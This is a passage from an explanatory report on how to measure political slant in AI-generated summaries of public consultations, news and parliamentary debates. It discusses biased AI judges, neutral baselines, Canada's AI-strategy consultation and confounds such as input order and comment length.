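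Ludwig and colleagues also find that combining corrected AI labels with a validation sample often gives more precise estimates than the validation sample alone. But when Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on a hard task, Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none was accurate enough to improve on using the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Deciding which side an error helps is probably closer to the hard task, so an agency that can afford 200 careful human labels should analyze those labels alone before it adds an AI judge.

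### Evidence that AI judges lean

Several studies suggest that AI models often make lopsided mistakes when judging political text. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models recognized only 19.2 per cent of "Far Left" content and 2.0 per cent of "Far Right" content.

The direction of slant can depend on the judge. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models classify news articles as left, centre or right. They scored the direction of each model's mistakes, with positive numbers for mistakes that moved articles to the right. On immigration, GPT-4o mini scored 0.23 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.12, both statistically significant. The mix of articles affects these scores, but both models read the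 same articles, so the difference in direction comes from the models. On race and racism, Gemini scored −0.61 and GPT-4o mini −0.09. A judge that seems balanced on one subject may therefore be slanted on another, so the validation sample has to come from the subject of the rule or bill being summarised. Newer models may behave differently.

A model can also be more even-handed as a writer than as a judge. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas and political controversies. The models' own answers were fairly neutral, but when they judged answers from each side, they were much more likely to prefer one. GPT-4o rarely took a neutral position unless the prompt offered one, so an AI judge of summaries needs "neither" as an explicit choice.

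None of these studies asked a model which side an error in a summary helps, so their rates can't be used as estimates of *a* and *b*. But their results make it unsafe to assume that *a* and *b* are equal.

### Mixed panels, blinding and second judges

The correction treats the hand labels as true. If the labelers are slanted, the corrected share will be slanted in the same direction, so choosing them well matters as much as the arithmetic.

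In the largest study of partisan raters, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions, side by side and without the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that raters from both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker left-leaning slant in the models of seven. Because Democrats also saw this slant, the result can't be explained by Republican raters alone.

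Averages across the parties hide some of this. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average, although Republicans saw a slant in them. A study with a mixed panel should therefore report each side's labels separately. Suppose judges who support a rule make the lopsided mistakes described earlier and record an even split as 60 to 40, while judges who oppose it make the opposite mistakes and record 40 to 60. The average is right only because the two leans happen to be equal.

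The raters also judged how slanted the answers seemed, with no source text to check them against. Hall acknowledges that what users perceive as neutral may not be factually correct. In a study of summaries, the judges have the source and can point to specific errors. Party membership may also be the wrong way to choose judges. For the lead-testing rule, a panel of utility managers and residents would represent the sides of the dispute better than one of Republicans and Democrats.

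Blinding means hiding from judges any information that could sway them and that they don't need. They should not know which system or version wrote a summary, particularly if the agency has just paid for an update that is meant to make it fairer. They usually can't be blind to the side, since they have to know each side's arguments to label an error, but names and party labels can often go. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about countries in conflict, combined several such safeguards:

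- The main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and the study tested no other Anthropic model.
- A second judge from another developer, GLM-4.7, rescored every pair of responses.
- Both judges rescored some pairs with the countries' names masked.
- Two people assessed 50 pairs without seeing the AI scores.

Masking changed the scores only slightly, the two AI judges ranked the models consistently, and the main judge agreed reasonably well with the human judges. By contrast, *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a single AI judge to grade the political neutrality of summaries from 1 to 5, and left an expert human evaluation to future work.

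People who label the validation sample must not see the AI judge's verdict, because they may drift towards agreeing with it and make the judge look more accurate than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict on its labeling form and tested whether this affected the labels, but the test had only a 35 per cent chance of detecting an effect of ten percentage points.

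Agreement between judges is easy to overrate because some of it happens by chance. If two judges each label 90 per cent of errors as helping opponents, they will agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two judges actually agree on 91 per cent, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

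A high kappa doesn't rule out a lean that the judges share. In Anthropic's published test of whether models respond even-handedly to political requests, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92 per cent of the ratings, and Claude Opus 4.1 did on 94 per cent. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed on only 85 per cent. The models could be better graders, or they could have the same blind spots. In the news study by Zhang, Mao and Cambria, models from two developers, Qwen and DeepSeek, had almost the same pattern of mistakes, with scores of −0.52 and −0.49 on race and 0.23 and 0.20 on elections. Using a judge from a different developer removes the risk that a model favours its own family's writing, but only a comparison with people can expose a lean that models have in common.

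Disagreements between judges deserve a closer look than an overall rate provides. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 and the Claude grader differed most on Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's staff read those cases and found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. In a study of summaries, it is useful to check whether the disagreements run mostly one way. If one judge says "opponents" where the other says "supporters" 30 times, and the reverse happens 5 times, the first judge counts 25 more errors under "opponents" than the second does. One judge may be slanted, or one may be less accurate on both sides, which pulls an uneven split towards 50 per cent. The validation sample can help distinguish these explanations because it shows each judge's accuracy for each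 side.

### Comments with more than one reasonable reading

Public comments are a hard test because careful readers may disagree about a comment's main point. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,260 comments to the US Department of Agriculture on a rule about which foods shops must stock to take part in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. The researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium to record whether each commenter supported or opposed the rule and to name the main argument in one or two words. They repeated this with five versions of the prompt.

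All four models identified commenters' positions well, with average accuracy ranging from 92.7 to 95.6 per cent on 150 comments that the researchers had labeled by hand. If those rates hold for the whole docket, each model misread the positions of between about 55 and 92 commenters, but the accuracy figures don't show whether those commenters came equally from both sides.

The main arguments the models identified varied far more. Mistral Medium produced an average of 137 different themes and GPT-5.4 produced 237. All four models agreed on both position and theme for only 1.4 per cent of comments, and for 78.3 per cent they gave three or four different themes. Some of these differences are only in wording. For example, one of these comments received labels such as "Reduced Access", "Access Exception", "Access" and "Food Access", which an official might read as much the same point.

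The researchers then gave the models a list of 17 arguments that experts had drawn up for the same docket. Full agreement rose to 29.9 per cent, and the share of comments with three or four themes fell to 12.4 per cent. But the models matched the human choice of argument only 41 to 70 per cent of the time. Mistral Medium was the least accurate on arguments after being the most accurate on positions in the first test, so an agency that chose its model by accuracy on positions could have picked the worst one for reporting what commenters argued. Najera and colleagues conclude that the list suppressed disagreement without resolving it.

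They also ran a relabelling study on 40 comments, drawn equally from four groups: those on which the models had agreed, split two ways, split more widely, or disagreed about the position. The models and one human annotator labeled each comment independently. Each model then saw the four models' labels, the annotator saw all the labels the models had produced, and both the models and the annotator could revise their own labels.

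| | Labels revised, of 40 | Revised to match another labeler | Revised to a new theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| Human annotator | 21 | 12 | 9 |

The labelers did not reliably agree more after seeing other readings. For one short comment about "food deserts", the number of distinct themes rose from two to four. The counts measure how often labels changed, not whether they improved, and they depend on which labels the researchers treated as equivalent. Of Llama's revised labels, 20 counted as new before the researchers merged some groups by hand, and 12 did afterward. The study also used only one annotator and one docket, so it can't show how much people would disagree with each other.

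Some of the differences could affect a measure of slant. A trainee dietitian from rural Wisconsin wrote that families with little transport use SNAP benefits at small local shops. Gemini first labeled the letter "Improves participant nutrition", which sounds like a benefit of the rule. The annotator chose "Rule changes accelerate food insecurity", an argument against it. If a summary left this point out, a judge who agreed with Gemini would say the omission helped the rule's opponents, while a judge who agreed with the annotator would say it helped supporters.

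The Rogan-Gladen correction can't be used here because it requires a true label. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their differences by a fixed rule. Najera and colleagues would rather keep every labeler's reading and send the disputed comments to a human reviewer. That keeps one model's reading from being treated as the only one, but it doesn't measure slant. A study can still report a range. Suppose judges from both sides agree that 45 of 100 errors help opponents and 35 help supporters, but can't agree on the other 20. The opponents' share is then between 45 and 65 per cent, which includes an even split, so the study has not established a lean. If the agreed errors had split 60 to 20, the range would have been 60 to 80 per cent, and most errors would have helped opponents however the disputed ones were counted.

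### What similarity and sentiment scores miss

Automatic scores seem to avoid the problem of slanted judges. One common kind uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two lists match, with 1 for an exact match.

Zhang, Mao and Cambria used this method on 1,018 political events that left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets had all covered. Four models wrote neutral summaries of the centrist articles, and the researchers measured how similar each summary was to the left-leaning and right-leaning articles on the same event. The summaries from all four models were usually about equally close to both. Gemini's summaries leaned further towards the right-leaning articles than the other models' did, by 0.003 to 0.005. These differences were statistically significant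 but were only 0.08 to 0.14 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

It is hard to say what a gap of 0.005 would mean to a reader, since it could come from a missing argument, a few loaded words or a difference in style. The researchers also did not measure how close the centrist articles were to each side, so the scores can't be used to separate a lean in the summaries from one already in the source. The comparison between models is sounder because they all summarized the same articles, but the embeddings came from a Qwen model, and Qwen was one of the four models tested.

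Embeddings are better at recognizing a topic than a position on it. When Najera and colleagues used them to group similar themes, the software put "healthy food access", an argument for the rule, together with "reduced food access", an argument against it. The researchers had to separate them by hand. A summary that reversed a commenter's argument could therefore score as very similar to the original. Similarity scores are still useful for finding summaries that are off the subject, or for flagging that a system's output has changed after an update so a judge can find out why.

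Sentiment scores measure whether a text's wording is positive or negative, not which side it helps. "Lead is poisoning our children" and "this rule will bankrupt our town" are both strongly negative, but they support opposite sides of the lead-testing rule. An agency could use sentiment scores better by comparing each summary with its source, then checking whether the summaries soften one side's language more than the other's. That could catch a summarizer that makes only the opponents sound calm. It would probably miss the omission of the resident's test kit, because the manager mentioned the kit in a neutral tone.

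## What a neutral summary would contain

Whether a summary gives one side too much room depends on the neutral baseline, the standard for what an unslanted summary would contain. The same summary may favour a rule's opponents under one reasonable baseline and its supporters under another, so a finding of slant is incomplete without a stated baseline.

### One docket and three baselines

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments on a proposed rule. Of these, 900 oppose the rule and make 12 distinct arguments between them, while 100 support it and make 4. The agency wants a short list of the main arguments. It could use any of these baselines:

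- Equal space gives each side the same number of arguments, so half of the list should come from opponents.
- Proportional space gives each side the same share of the list as it has of the comments, so opponents should get 900/1,000, or 90 per cent.
- Equal coverage includes the same fraction of each side's distinct arguments, so opponents should get 12/16, or 75 per cent.

The lean is the opponents' share of the list minus the share they would have under the baseline. The table gives it in percentage points for three possible summaries.

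| Arguments in the summary | Equal space | Proportional space | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 opposing, 4 supporting | Passes | Favours supporters by 40 | Favours supporters by 25 |
| 9 opposing, 1 supporting | Favours opponents by 40 | Passes | Favours opponents by 15 |
| 6 opposing, 2 supporting | Favours opponents by 25 | Favours supporters by 15 | Passes |

The summary with four arguments from each side contains all of the supporters' arguments but only a third of the opponents'. The one with nine opposing arguments and one supporting argument contains three quarters of the opponents' arguments and a quarter of the supporters'. The one with six opposing and two supporting arguments contains half of each side's. This last summary favours opponents if the baseline is equal space and supporters if it is proportional space. No summary of this docket can pass more than one of the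 tests, because each requires different shares. All three require the same shares only when both sides send equally many comments and make equally many arguments.

The choice between equal and proportional space also affects how real systems rank. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had 13 open-weight models summarize groups of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles about the same event. They scored the summaries on one measure of equal space and another of proportional space. Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5 72B came closest to equal space but were furthest from proportional space. Part of this reversal may arise because one measure classifies each sentence and the other classifies the whole summary.

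### The case for each baseline

Equal space suits a legislator preparing for a debate, who needs the best arguments from both sides however many letters each side sent. It is easy to check, and an organized campaign gains nothing by sending another 10,000 letters. It also suits two-sided sources, such as the radio debate from which Copilot reported only one view. In a docket, however, it can give one eccentric commenter as much room as the other 999. Each side's share also depends on how the researcher divides the sides. If the researcher separates opponents who find the rule too strict from those who find it too weak, the supporters' share falls from a half to a third.

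Proportional space is best when the government wants to know how common each view is. Canada's government gave no figures for this when it summarized a 2025 public consultation on its AI strategy. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* therefore counted keywords in the responses and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 per cent of entries and language about harms in 34.6 per cent. The count is crude, since "ethical" counted towards harms even if the writer was praising a company's ethics. But a reader of the official report could not have known that the two themes appeared about equally often.

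The weakness of proportional space is that the people who respond are not a random sample of the public. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines like Canada's favour those with time and resources. The numbers can also be faked. Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 20 million comments on its net neutrality proposals, largely because of a bot farm. They also find that dockets with thousands of comments, once rare, are becoming more common.

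Duplicates alone can change the baseline. If 800 of the 900 opposing comments in the example are copies of one letter, opponents have 90 per cent of the comments but only 101 of the 201 distinct texts, just over half. Small groups can also disappear from a short summary. If supporters have 10 per cent of the comments, their proportional share of a list of five arguments is half an argument, which a summarizer could round down to nothing. Language models may make this worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that their summaries of public deliberations tend to under-represent minority positions.

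Equal coverage is closest to how US law treats comments. Marcum and Paine, former federal officials who read and answered public comments, write that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of the distinct arguments matters instead. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted policy feedback, points out that the Act asks for "data, views, or arguments". In the comments collected for that benchmark, industry wrote mainly about costs, labour unions about safety and law firms about the agency's statutory authority. A proportional summary might drop the question of authority because only a few law firms raised it, even though a court could overturn the rule on that ground.

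Equal coverage is difficult because someone has to decide which arguments are distinct. The four models that labeled the comments on food-shop rules, for example, found very different numbers of themes. If someone merges the opponents' 12 arguments into 6 but leaves the supporters' 4 alone, the opponents' fair share drops from 75 to 60 per cent. People from both sides should therefore check the list of arguments before anyone reads a summary. Equal coverage also counts a weak argument the same as a strong one, although an agency can reduce this problem by listing only the arguments it would have to answer.

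For rulemaking, equal coverage of those arguments is probably the best main baseline. The summary can still report the balance of opinion in one sentence, such as "900 of 1,000 comments oppose the rule", without taking space from the supporters' arguments. A study should fix its baseline in advance, because a researcher who chooses one after seeing the results could report the six-and-two summary as slanted in either direction. Comparing summaries of matched versions of a document, described later, avoids most of this choice.

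### Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

The Canadian consultation is a useful test of these ideas because the government published both the responses and its summary. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, ran it in October 2025, and more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 answers to its 26 questions. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the department used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find common themes, and human reviewers checked and refined the results.

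Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, audited ISED's summaries of two of the eight topics. The audit covered 2,496 responses on education and skills and 2,757 on safe AI and public trust. These 5,253 responses came from only 2,861 people, because 2,392 responded on both topics, so the two sets of results are not independent.

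Each official summary had six sentences. Mahajan used embeddings to compare every response with every sentence. A response's coverage score is its cosine similarity to whichever sentence is closest:

coverage of response *i* = the largest of cos(*i*, sentence 1), …, cos(*i*, sentence 6)

For comparison, Mahajan drew six responses at random 2,000 times, each time recalculating all the scores as if those six were the summary. On education, the official summary's average coverage was 0.514, 9.1 per cent below the random draws' average of 0.565. On trust, it was 0.533, 8.0 per cent below the random draws' 0.579.

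Mahajan calls a respondent "excluded" if their response's score is more than one standard deviation below the average for the topic. Scores fall below that line for 16.9 per cent of responses on education and 15.3 per cent on trust. These percentages are weak evidence of the summaries' quality, because about 16 per cent of values fall that far below the average in any bell-shaped distribution. If a better summary raised every score by the same amount, the same people would still count as excluded.

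Differences between groups of respondents are more informative. Software sorted the responses into clusters with similar content, and GPT-4o-mini named most of them after reading the ten responses nearest the centre of each. These are some of the 16 clusters:

| Cluster | Topic | Responses | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology implementation | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
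| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community engagement | Education | 304 | 34.5% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | Trust | 321 | 33.0% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills for digital economy | Education | 335 | 0.0% |
| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 503 | 0.0% |

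Mahajan concludes that exclusion concentrates among people who criticize or reject AI, but some clusters do not fit this pattern. The cluster sceptical of AI in education has almost no excluded responses, and the published figures imply that at most about 10 of the 415 responses in another cluster, "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness", are excluded. By contrast, half of the responses in a cluster that favours transparency and regulation are excluded.

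The pattern remains when these sceptical clusters are counted as critics, though it is weaker than the 88 per cent figure suggests. On each topic, three clusters have names that express criticism, opposition or distrust. On education, about 34 per cent of the responses in those clusters are excluded, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. On trust, the figures are about 30 and 8 per cent.

### Whether the Canadian summaries were slanted

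Mahajan treats a low coverage score as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the summary left someone's view out. In Mahajan's example, a summary turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement", and the similarity score falls even though the summary has arguably kept the point. Embeddings also capture topic better than position.

Six randomly chosen responses are an odd standard for a summary because they would make a poor briefing, and Mahajan describes the comparison as "diagnostic rather than prescriptive". The comparison also unfairly favors the responses, which are likely to resemble other people's responses in style, whereas the summary uses official prose. The gap between their scores is only about 0.05 on the similarity scale. Being among the shortest fifth of responses lowered a response's score by about 0.04, so features unrelated to a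 person's position can affect the score.

A six-sentence summary can't give a sentence to each of the nine education clusters. People in the distrust cluster wrote 7 per cent of the responses on trust, so under proportional space they would get less than half a sentence. Six random draws would miss that cluster about 65 per cent of the time. Under equal coverage, any distinct argument these people made should have the same chance of inclusion as an argument from a larger cluster.

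The critical clusters together contain about a third of the responses on each topic, so a summary that allocated space proportionally would give them two of its six sentences. The trust summary roughly meets that standard. One of its sentences lists concerns such as bias and privacy breaches, and another says that "many expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI". The education summary has only one sentence of concerns, about job displacement, environmental harm and cognitive dependency, and doesn't mention that some respondents opposed AI in education altogether. By this rough count, the case for slant is stronger on education than on trust.

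Mahajan's sentence-level analysis supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o-mini compared each of the six sentences in the education summary with the ten responses most similar to it. It judged that four sentences softened or abstracted what people had written and that one reversed their position. The summary reported that respondents emphasized critical thinking "over narrow technical training", while the people who wrote the closest responses wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace training focused on AI. This is better evidence than a similarity score because a reader can check the sentence against the responses. But the model's judgements on the trust summary varied too much between runs for Mahajan to use them, and its judgements on the education summary, though consistent, could still be wrong.

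Even if the summaries are slanted, the audit can't show that AI caused it. ISED's staff reviewed the work at several stages, and the final report paraphrased some of the models' output and copied other parts. BetaKit notes that ISED did not disclose its prompts or explain how it measured the 90 per cent success rate it claimed for sorting responses. Mahajan attributes the gap to a structural property of AI summarization, but showing this would require comparing the AI summaries with ones people wrote from the same responses without AI. Officials summarizing by hand might also have preferred constructive suggestions to outright rejection.

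Critics' views also became less visible in shorter accounts of the consultation. The full report describes stakeholders as divided between optimism and scepticism, in a passage on overall considerations that Mahajan did not score. ISED's web page, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, reduces the trust topic to three bullet points about oversight, risks, compliance and AI literacy, none of which mentions scepticism. An official who read only the web page would learn which safeguards respondents wanted but not that many distrusted the technology.

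The report also summarized 32 papers from a government-appointed panel of experts. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, argues that the experts disagreed about regulation, with some wanting to move quickly and others warning that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms. The government's summary reported "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulation. If Geist is right, omitting this disagreement helped those who favour regulation, whereas the public summaries may have understated opposition to AI. Geist had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarize the papers and asked them specifically for areas of disagreement, which may explain some of the contrast with the official version.

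### Balanced input and the missing centre

Choosing documents for which the baselines agree avoids a dispute over which baseline to use. An agency could draw 40 comments from each side of a docket, selected so that both sides make the same number of distinct arguments and write at similar length. Equal space, proportional space and equal coverage would then all give each side half of the summary. Such a set is artificial, however, and a system that treats it fairly might still neglect a heavily outnumbered side.

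Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test on news. They gave each of 13 models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles about the same event, in random order, and estimated the political leaning of the summaries. Each leaning should make up about a third of an even-handed system's output. All 13 models produced too little centrist content, between 4.1 and 22.3 per cent.

A common way to report political lean is a single number, such as the share of right-leaning content minus the share of left-leaning content. The following table compares that number with the distance from equal thirds, which is the share of content that would have to change category to make the split even. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each share and 33.3 per cent.

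| Model | Left | Centre | Right | Right minus left | Distance from equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.3% | 4.1% | 47.5% | −0.8 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% | +24.5 | 18 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% | +40.5 | 32 |

Qwen2.5 3B looks almost perfectly neutral on the left-right score, even though it leaves out nearly all centrist content, because its excess of left-leaning content cancels its excess of right-leaning content. Any summary with equal left and right shares scores zero, whether the centre has a third of the content or none. Qwen2.5 72B scores much worse but is closer to an even split between left, centre and right. Distance from an even split reflects the missing centre, but it doesn't show whether a summary leans left or right.

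The shortage of centrist content may be partly an artefact of the measurement. The articles' labels come from ratings of their publishers, and a centrist outlet can publish a partisan article. The researchers used an automatic classifier to judge what each summary contained. If that classifier rarely recognizes centrist writing, it would undercount it in every model's output, which is the pattern they found. Human ratings of a sample of the summaries would help test this. Measurement error is less likely to explain the differences between models, because every model summarized the same articles and the same classifier judged all the summaries. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

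Commenters on policy dockets can also hold middle positions. The utility manager in the lead-testing example supports testing twice a year but wants an extra year for small utilities. Suppose a third of commenters support the rule as written, a third oppose it, and a third, like her, would support it with changes. A summary that divided its space equally between outright supporters and outright opponents would score zero on support minus opposition, but it would omit the proposed changes, which might have been the easiest part of the docket for the agency to act on.

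## Causes of one-sided error that are not favouritism

The coin-toss test of systems A and B was fair because each side had sent 50 comments. Suppose instead that 800 comments oppose a rule and 200 support it, and that the summarizer misreports 5 per cent of each group in ways that hurt the commenter's side. That makes 40 errors against opponents and 10 against supporters. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about once in 42,000 trials, so a test against an even split would indicate a slant against opponents, even though every comment had the same chance of error.

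The correct comparison is between error rates, and it can also reveal a slant that an even split hides:

| | 800 opposing comments | 200 supporting comments | Difference in rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors split 40 to 10 | 5% | 5% | 0 points (−3.4 to 3.4) |
| Errors split 25 to 25 | 3.1% | 12.5% | 9.4 points (4.6 to 14.1) |

In the second row, the coin-toss test would find nothing, although the summarizer is four times as likely to misreport a supporter as an opponent. The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors either way. With error rates *p*<sub>O</sub> and *p*<sub>S</sub> and comment counts *n*<sub>O</sub> and *n*<sub>S</sub>, the standard error is:

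√[*p*<sub>O</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>O</sub>)/*n*<sub>O</sub> + *p*<sub>S</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>S</sub>)/*n*<sub>S</sub>]

The error rate should be measured per opportunity for error, and a single comment may contain several. If a summarizer misreports 1 per cent of all claims, it will make at least one error in 9.6 per cent of comments with ten claims but in only 2 per cent of comments with two. Dividing errors by claims removes that difference, but the rate per claim can still differ between the sides for reasons unrelated to their views.

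### Position in the input

A summarizer that reads many comments at once may use some parts of its input more than others. This can cause one-sided error if the comments are in order of filing and one side's arrive together, for example when a campaign's letters come in the first week and trade associations wait for the deadline.

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested whether the order of source articles affects a summary, using 40 sets of three news articles on abortion. Each set had one article that supported abortion rights, one that opposed them and one neutral article, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized every set in all six possible orders. On BERTScore, which uses embeddings to match the words of two texts by meaning, summaries were 0.02 to 0.04 closer to an article when it came first. This was true for all three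 stances, so if the supportive article had always come first, the effect could have looked like a slant towards abortion rights. Measures of shared wording and factual support showed no significant effect.

Newer models may be less sensitive to position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models by putting the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and changing that document's position. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 percentage points between its best and worst positions. DeepSeek-V4's varied by 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic. However, finding one answer is probably easier than deciding which of 20 documents deserve space in a summary. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier research, which found that some models favour the beginning of their input and others the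 end, and that the pattern changes with length. An agency therefore has to test its own system on inputs of the length it usually handles.

Shuffling the order of the input separates the effect of position from slant, because slant persists wherever the points appear. For example, suppose a summarizer omits 10 per cent of the required points in the first half of its input and 30 per cent in the second half. A slanted version would omit a further 10 per cent of supporters' points in both halves.

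| Points omitted (opponents / supporters) | Opponents' comments first | Supporters' comments first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed system | 10% / 30% | 30% / 10% | 20% / 20% |
| Slanted system | 10% / 40% | 30% / 20% | 20% / 30% |

Averaging over both orders cancels the position effect and leaves the 10-point slant. In a docket where the sides are mixed, averaging over several random orders does the same.

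The effect of position within a single comment is harder to test. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that about 6 per cent of summaries were noticeably closer to the first third of the source than to the middle. That isn't necessarily an error, because many writers put their main point first. When the researchers shuffled the sentences of product reviews, the share of Llama 3 8B's summaries whose tone differed from the review's rose from 14.5 to 21.2 per cent. Shuffling sentences can break a comment's argument, so moving whole sections is a safer test.

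### Length, form letters and writing quality

If every summary is about 100 words long, a forty-page comment will lose more of its required points than a one-page letter. Stratifying, which means comparing the sides only within groups of similar comments, shows whether length explains a gap. In this example, an error is a summary that omits the commenter's main argument:

| | Opponents | Supporters |
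|---|---|---|
| Short comments | 4 errors in 100 (4%) | 16 errors in 400 (4%) |
| Long comments | 80 errors in 400 (20%) | 20 errors in 100 (20%) |
| All comments | 84 errors in 500 (16.8%) | 36 errors in 500 (7.2%) |

Overall, opponents' error rate is more than twice as high, but the two sides' rates are equal among short comments and among long ones. Length doesn't increase every type of error. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), a large audit of news summaries, found that summaries of longer articles were slightly more accurate, other things being equal. It measured accuracy as the share of a summary's sentences that the article supported, so omissions didn't lower the score.

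Form letters can make one side's error rate depend on a single text. Suppose that 600 of the 800 opposing comments are copies of one letter, and that the summarizer misreports 10 of the other 200. The opponents' error rate is 1.25 per cent (10/800) if the summarizer gets every copy of the letter right, and 76 per cent (610/800) if it gets every copy wrong. Counting each distinct text once gives 10 or 11 errors in 201 texts, about 5 per cent either way. But misreading the letter still misrepresents 600 people, so a study should report form letters separately from individually written comments.

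Poor writing can also cause errors, for instance when a commenter buries the main request in a digression. If only one side hires lawyers, summaries of the other side's comments may contain more of these errors. One way to account for this is to compare comments of similar clarity, which requires ratings from a panel that includes both sides. Another is to vary the writing while keeping the argument fixed. The next section describes an experiment with 182 comments that includes results on writing quality.

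With several features to consider, the strata soon become too small, and regression is more practical. A logistic regression models the odds of an error:

log(odds of error) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>·side + β<sub>2</sub>·log(length) + β<sub>3</sub>·position + β<sub>4</sub>·position² + …

Here "side" is 1 for opponents and 0 for supporters. The squared term allows for errors that peak in the middle of the input. If β<sub>1</sub> is 0.7, the odds of an error are about twice as high (e<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ 2) for an opponent's comment as for a supporter's comment with the same listed features. The data must include comments from both sides at each length and position. If only opponents write long comments, a regression can't show whether length or side caused the errors in them.

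### Summaries of European Parliament debates

Shuffling a debate would separate speeches from the replies to them. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, therefore used regression to study position, language and party. They took 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, a period for which official English translations exist. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small open-weight models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, summarized each debate in English, once from the multilingual transcript and once from the translation. They did so in four ways, which made 2,000 summaries in all:

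- summarizing the whole transcript at once
- doing the same with an instruction to give all speakers equal attention
- summarizing each speech under headings such as position, argument and proposal, then combining the results
- adding a middle stage that first brought together all the positions, all the arguments and so on

Another model, Qwen3, read each summary without the transcript and wrote down what the summary said about each speaker's position. BERTScore then scored the summary by comparing this reconstruction with the actual speech. In a made-up debate about doughnuts, this method scored an accurate paraphrase slightly higher (0.56) than a summary that swapped two speakers' positions (0.50). BERTScore applied to the whole summary wrongly scored the swapped version higher, at 0.72 against 0.62 for the paraphrase. Three annotators checked Qwen3's reconstructions for 30 speakers, and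 96 per cent of their ratings were favourable.

Cunningham and colleagues publish their regression coefficients, which imply these scores for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate:

| | Whole transcript: start | Middle | End | With the extra middle stage: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
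| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

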